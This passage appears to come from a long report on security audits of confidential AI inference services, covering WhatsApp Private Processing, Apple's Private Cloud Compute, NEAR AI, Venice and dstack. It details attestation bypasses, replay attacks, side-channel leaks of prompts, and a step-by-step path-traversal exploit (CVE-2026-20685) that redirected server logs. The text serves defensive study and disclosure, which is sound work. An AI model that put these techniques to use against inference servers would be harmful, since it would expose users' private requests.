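Meta commissioned two reviews of Private Processing, and both firms published long reports detailing individual findings. The first, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes four weeks of work by six Trail of Bits consultants. The consultants had the source code and access to Meta's deployed machines, and they ran the service's virtual machine images under hypervisors they had modified. This let them test how the guest's software handles a hostile host, which the review of Google's service left out.

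Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of those eight. In each, a compromised server would still have passed the phone's attestation check.

| Flaw | What an insider could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The guest loaded settings after the hardware had measured it | Used a setting to load hostile code that copied every message | The guest rejects dangerous settings |
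| The measurement did not cover the hardware tables, as in BadAML | Described fake devices with access to private memory | A new bootloader verifies the tables |
| The phone believed the firmware version stated in the report | Passed off old, breakable firmware as current | The phone checks the version in AMD's certificate |
| The report contained nothing fresh from the phone | Replayed one stolen report and its keys from a fake server indefinitely | The report includes a random number from the phone's TLS connection |

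Meta's last fix was marked "resolved", but it addressed only the reported attack. Adding the phone's random number stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation report. Sardar and colleagues later used a different kind of analysis and found that this method of tying a report to a connection does not stop a live relay. Trail of Bits now recommends binding the report to a value derived from the whole handshake.

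Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four, two of them high-severity. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Hess and colleagues also note that outsiders can't rebuild the service's images from public source code, which makes it hard for the public to verify the system from end to end.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists among its findings the possibility that tokenization leaks users' data through the processor's cache, and gives it the lowest rating, informational. Experiments the following year showed how serious this kind of leak could be. TDXRay recovered whole prompts through it on Intel processors, and SNPeek measured similar signals on AMD processors, which Meta uses.

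NCC Group carried out the second review, spending 115 person-days mainly on reading source code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end. In one, the hypervisor could have given the guest an extra network card through which private data might leave. In another, an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws indefinitely. NCC Group counted this second problem among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated what looks like the same problem as informational. Severity ratings depend on which attacker the reviewers have in mind, so a customer can learn more by reading the findings than by only counting the high-severity ones.

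Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public log lists the identity numbers of Meta's machines, citing the physical access, special tools and expert knowledge an attacker would need. Their report is dated August 2025, and two months later the TEE.fail team undermined that judgement by showing how cheap such an attack could be. Listing the machines also does not stop a technician inside Meta's data centre from attacking them. Hess and colleagues were more cautious and recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers, though neither team attempted physical attacks.

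Both firms examined software that was still changing. Meta's white paper on the service, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), reached its third version in October 2026, more than a year after both reviews. Hess and colleagues recommended follow-up reviews of side channels, attacks from the host, and GPU attestation, which the model servers did not yet verify at the time.

### Reviews of the processor itself

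A cloud company can also review the chips it buys. Google reviewed Intel's TDX in 2023 and, with Intel, published a second review in 2026 that covered live migration. These reviews help every service built on TDX, because a flaw in the TDX module would undermine all of them.

Neither review measured the leak that TDXRay exploits. The 2023 reviewers suspected it after carefully reading the design, three years before anyone published how much it could reveal, but they had no hardware on which to test it. The 2026 review left it out of scope.

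Reviews of products built on TDX do not cover weaknesses in the chip itself. NCC Group (2025) found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for analysing sensitive data, when it ran on TDX. The 2025 TEE.fail attack does not contradict that result, because NCC Group assessed how the product uses TDX, while TEE.fail undermined an assumption the product has to make.

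### Apple's research programme

Apple invites anyone to look for flaws in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that runs the PCC server software in a virtual machine on an Apple-silicon Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can download the programs in each release, check that the transparency log is consistent, start a release, send prompts to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including those that create and check attestations.

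The ordinary programs in the research environment are identical to those on a real PCC server, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and the start-up process for the virtual machine. Researchers also can't use it to see how Apple configures its production servers. Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service from Apple devices and found that it accepted a token that the published source code should have rejected, which nobody could have discovered from the research environment alone.

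Apple pays for flaws according to what an attacker could achieve. When it opened the programme to everyone in 2024, it set these maximum rewards:

| Result | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attacker runs any code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attacker obtains a user's request data or sensitive information about the requests | $250,000 |
| An attacker in a privileged network position obtains request data or other sensitive information about the user | $150,000 |
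| An attacker in a privileged network position runs unattested code | $100,000 |
| A deployment or configuration mistake discloses data | $50,000 |

Bounties of this size may attract researchers who don't work for a consultancy, and they can keep looking for years, while a commissioned review ends after a few weeks. But a bounty pays only for successful findings, so it doesn't show how much unsuccessful searching took place. NCC Group states how many days its staff spent on each part of Google's system. If a month passes with no reported flaws in Apple's system, nobody outside Apple can tell whether many skilled people searched and found nothing or whether nobody looked.

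Apple also commissions accountants to examine whether its internal controls worked over the previous twelve months, and publishes the results every quarter in a SOC 3 report. The report covers how Apple sets up PCC servers, continues to verify them and protects the information in them, but the auditor expresses no opinion on Apple's AI services. A SOC 3 report can provide evidence that staff followed procedures in a data centre, which reading code cannot show. The examination does not search for software bugs, even in the processes it covers. The next case involves a bug in the program that sets up PCC servers.

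### CVE-2026-20685

Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, names the finder as Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of Sentry. Selmanaj used the Virtual Research Environment to examine `darwin-init`, the first ordinary program to run when a PCC server starts. It runs as root, the account with full administrative rights, and it downloads and installs the server's other software. Sentry describes how a malicious archive got past it, and Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* summarises the effects. The attack works as follows:

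1. The attacker supplies the server's start-up configuration, which tells `darwin-init` what to download. The configuration can state the expected hash of each download, but this is optional, so the attacker leaves it out.
2. The program reads the first four bytes of the downloaded archive to identify its format. In the common tar format, the identifying mark comes much later, at byte 257, so the program passes the archive to a general-purpose extractor.
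3. The extractor adds each file's name to the path of a temporary folder without checking the name. In a file name, "../" means "go up one folder". From `/var/tmp/darwin-init/cryptex/ID/`, four of these lead to `/var/`, so a file called `../../../../db/settings` ends up in `/var/db/`. This kind of flaw is called path traversal.
4. The archive also contains a properly structured software bundle. Without one, the installation check would fail and the server would never finish starting.
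5. The server restarts its programs with the attacker's file still on its disk. One of them, a logging program, runs if it finds a settings file in a particular place. The attacker's file provides those settings and directs the logs to the attacker's server.

After extracting an archive and before installing its contents, `darwin-init` calls a function that should validate the configuration, but that function was empty in Apple's published source code. Apple had also published the code for the logging program, which is meant to filter logs so that they don't accidentally disclose users' data.

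During test requests, the redirected logs included the app that made each request, the type of task, request identifiers, information used to group devices, the number of tokens and the model's response time. The number of input tokens gives the approximate length of a prompt. According to Cyber Security News, comments in Apple's source code mark some of this information as unsuitable for public logs.

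The redirected data listed by Cyber Security News include no text from prompts or answers. Selmanaj tested the attack only in the research environment, not on Apple's production servers. The attacker must also control the configuration a server receives at startup, which an ordinary user cannot do. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, gives Apple's description of the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position". How an insider would get into that position in a real Apple data centre has not been demonstrated.

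The flaw is still important because PCC's attestation measured the approved software but not the files on the writable disk that could change the software's behavior. A server with the attacker's file would have looked the same to a user's device as a clean one. Meta's unmeasured settings and hardware tables had the same effect, so capable teams have made this mistake more than once.

Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid $150,000, the maximum in its 2024 table for this kind of attacker. Cyber Security News says Apple rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, but MITRE attributes that score to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The case is good evidence that Apple's programme works for software, because an outsider with no access to Apple's buildings or staff found a flaw in the part of the system that starts before most of its protections.

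### Volunteers and the dstack audit

Smaller providers also publish much of their code and attestation evidence, but Miller knows of none that has a bug bounty for its private inference service. Volunteers do most of the checking. Their basic method is to collect the evidence that the hardware signs and look for anything the host could change without changing that evidence.

The most persistent outside researcher is teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI. Since July 2026 it has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released, dozens in all. In August it noted that the administrative routes of NEAR AI's inference engine required no password. In September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and the internet. teemoon acknowledges that it did not notice that one of the routes could run code or that the proxy had a bug. The attacker who broke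 in that November used both.

A public record of a weakness helps users only if someone acts on it. NEAR AI could have closed this attack path in August by setting a password, without knowing about either of the other bugs. Attackers can read the same public configuration and need only one complete path, while an auditor has to judge which of many possible weaknesses are worth investigating.

Volunteers did worse with Venice, where four reviews of the encryption code between March and November missed that Venice's server could replace the key used to encrypt answers. Miller wrote one, and Juraj Bednar, the Slovak founder of a hackerspace, wrote two. If each review had an independent 50% chance of spotting the flaw, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time. The reviewers may have shared a blind spot, since someone looking for gaps in attestation can easily miss a key that travels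 outside it. KTibow, who found the flaw, had been investigating which companies serve the models that others resell.

Miller knows of only one professional audit in this group, which Phala commissioned. It covers dstack, the toolkit that Phala and NEAR AI use to run their services and that Venice's encryption therefore also depends on. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes how two consultants spent nearly three weeks examining parts of the code and the operating system image. Their most serious finding was that dstack had built its guest firmware in a configuration that trusts the hypervisor, which TDX is supposed to treat as untrusted. Phala switched to another configuration that Intel's firmware project provides for hostile hosts.

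The consultants also found that a malicious host could replace a settings file with a link to the guest's kernel memory. The guest would then copy that memory and might reveal part of it in its error messages. In the standard test set-up, the attestation recorded changes to the application's configuration, but the key service did not check for them and handed out the same keys. A host could therefore add its own script and still receive the keys to the guest's encrypted data.

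zkSecurity recommended separate audits of the full key service and of the library that verifies Intel's attestations, because neither was in scope. The break-ins that Phala suffered in 2026 involved a management interface, a monitoring dashboard and a server running in developer bypass mode. An audit of code and images could not have established whether Phala would turn the protection on for every server a year later.

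### Why side-channel evidence comes from laboratories

The academic teams behind most of the processor attacks described earlier usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw to the vendor privately and agree on a publication date that gives the vendor time to prepare a fix or a notice. Customers don't know about the flaw during this delay, which can last for months, as it did with Heracles and Relocate-Vote.

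Academic researchers can publish their results even if the vendor disagrees with them. AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse, for example, but the researchers published anyway. This independence is the main advantage over a commissioned review, where the company agrees to the scope and often controls what the public sees. Academic teams also tend to publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the attack.

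Outside researchers have little choice but to test these systems in a laboratory. To observe a guest's page faults, a researcher has to replace or modify the hypervisor, which cloud companies do not let customers do. Even with permission, an experiment on a shared production server could expose real people's prompts. Researchers also need to repeat measurements thousands of times, restart the machine and sometimes damage it. The cloud company could run such tests on its own servers, but it has little incentive to publish embarrassing results.

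Laboratory attacks can prove that a particular processor leaks when it runs particular software, but not how much a busy commercial service leaks, how often anyone exploits the leaks, or whether the operator would notice. Other outsiders test live services, but only as customers or from the network. Dittmar and colleagues used Apple's tokens, McDonald and Bar Or used packet sizes, and HD Moore's team used planted secrets. These tests show how a real service behaves, but not what the host's administrator can see.

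Outside testing leaves a gap in the evidence about side channels in commercial services. Reviewers who are given access to a company's systems see the real software and settings but seldom measure side channels. Researchers who do measure them build their own version of the service, such as llama.cpp on a single core, and cannot be sure that it behaves like the commercial one. The company's tokenizer, for example, may be better or worse than the one in the experiment.

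The gap matters more in Apple's Google Cloud design because Apple relies on an attested host to keep side channels closed. The TDXRay experiments show why Apple attests the host but not how well that works. InfoQ and Jonathan Sandhu have commented on the design's structure and legal exposure, but their comments include no measurements. Apple has promised researchers access to live PCC servers in a research mode, but did not say in its announcement whether they will control the host as well as the guest. To test Apple's main claim, researchers would need administrator access to a host running the approved software, and permission to use every tool on it to watch a guest handle prompts.

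If a service attests only the guest, publishing its production image would let a laboratory run that image on its own server, under its own hypervisor, and measure what the real tokenizer reveals. Hess and colleagues asked Meta for something similar, including public tools that let researchers fetch its images, deploy them and check their measurements against the log. The tests would still lack the noise of a commercial data centre, but they would no longer depend on a stand-in for the production software.
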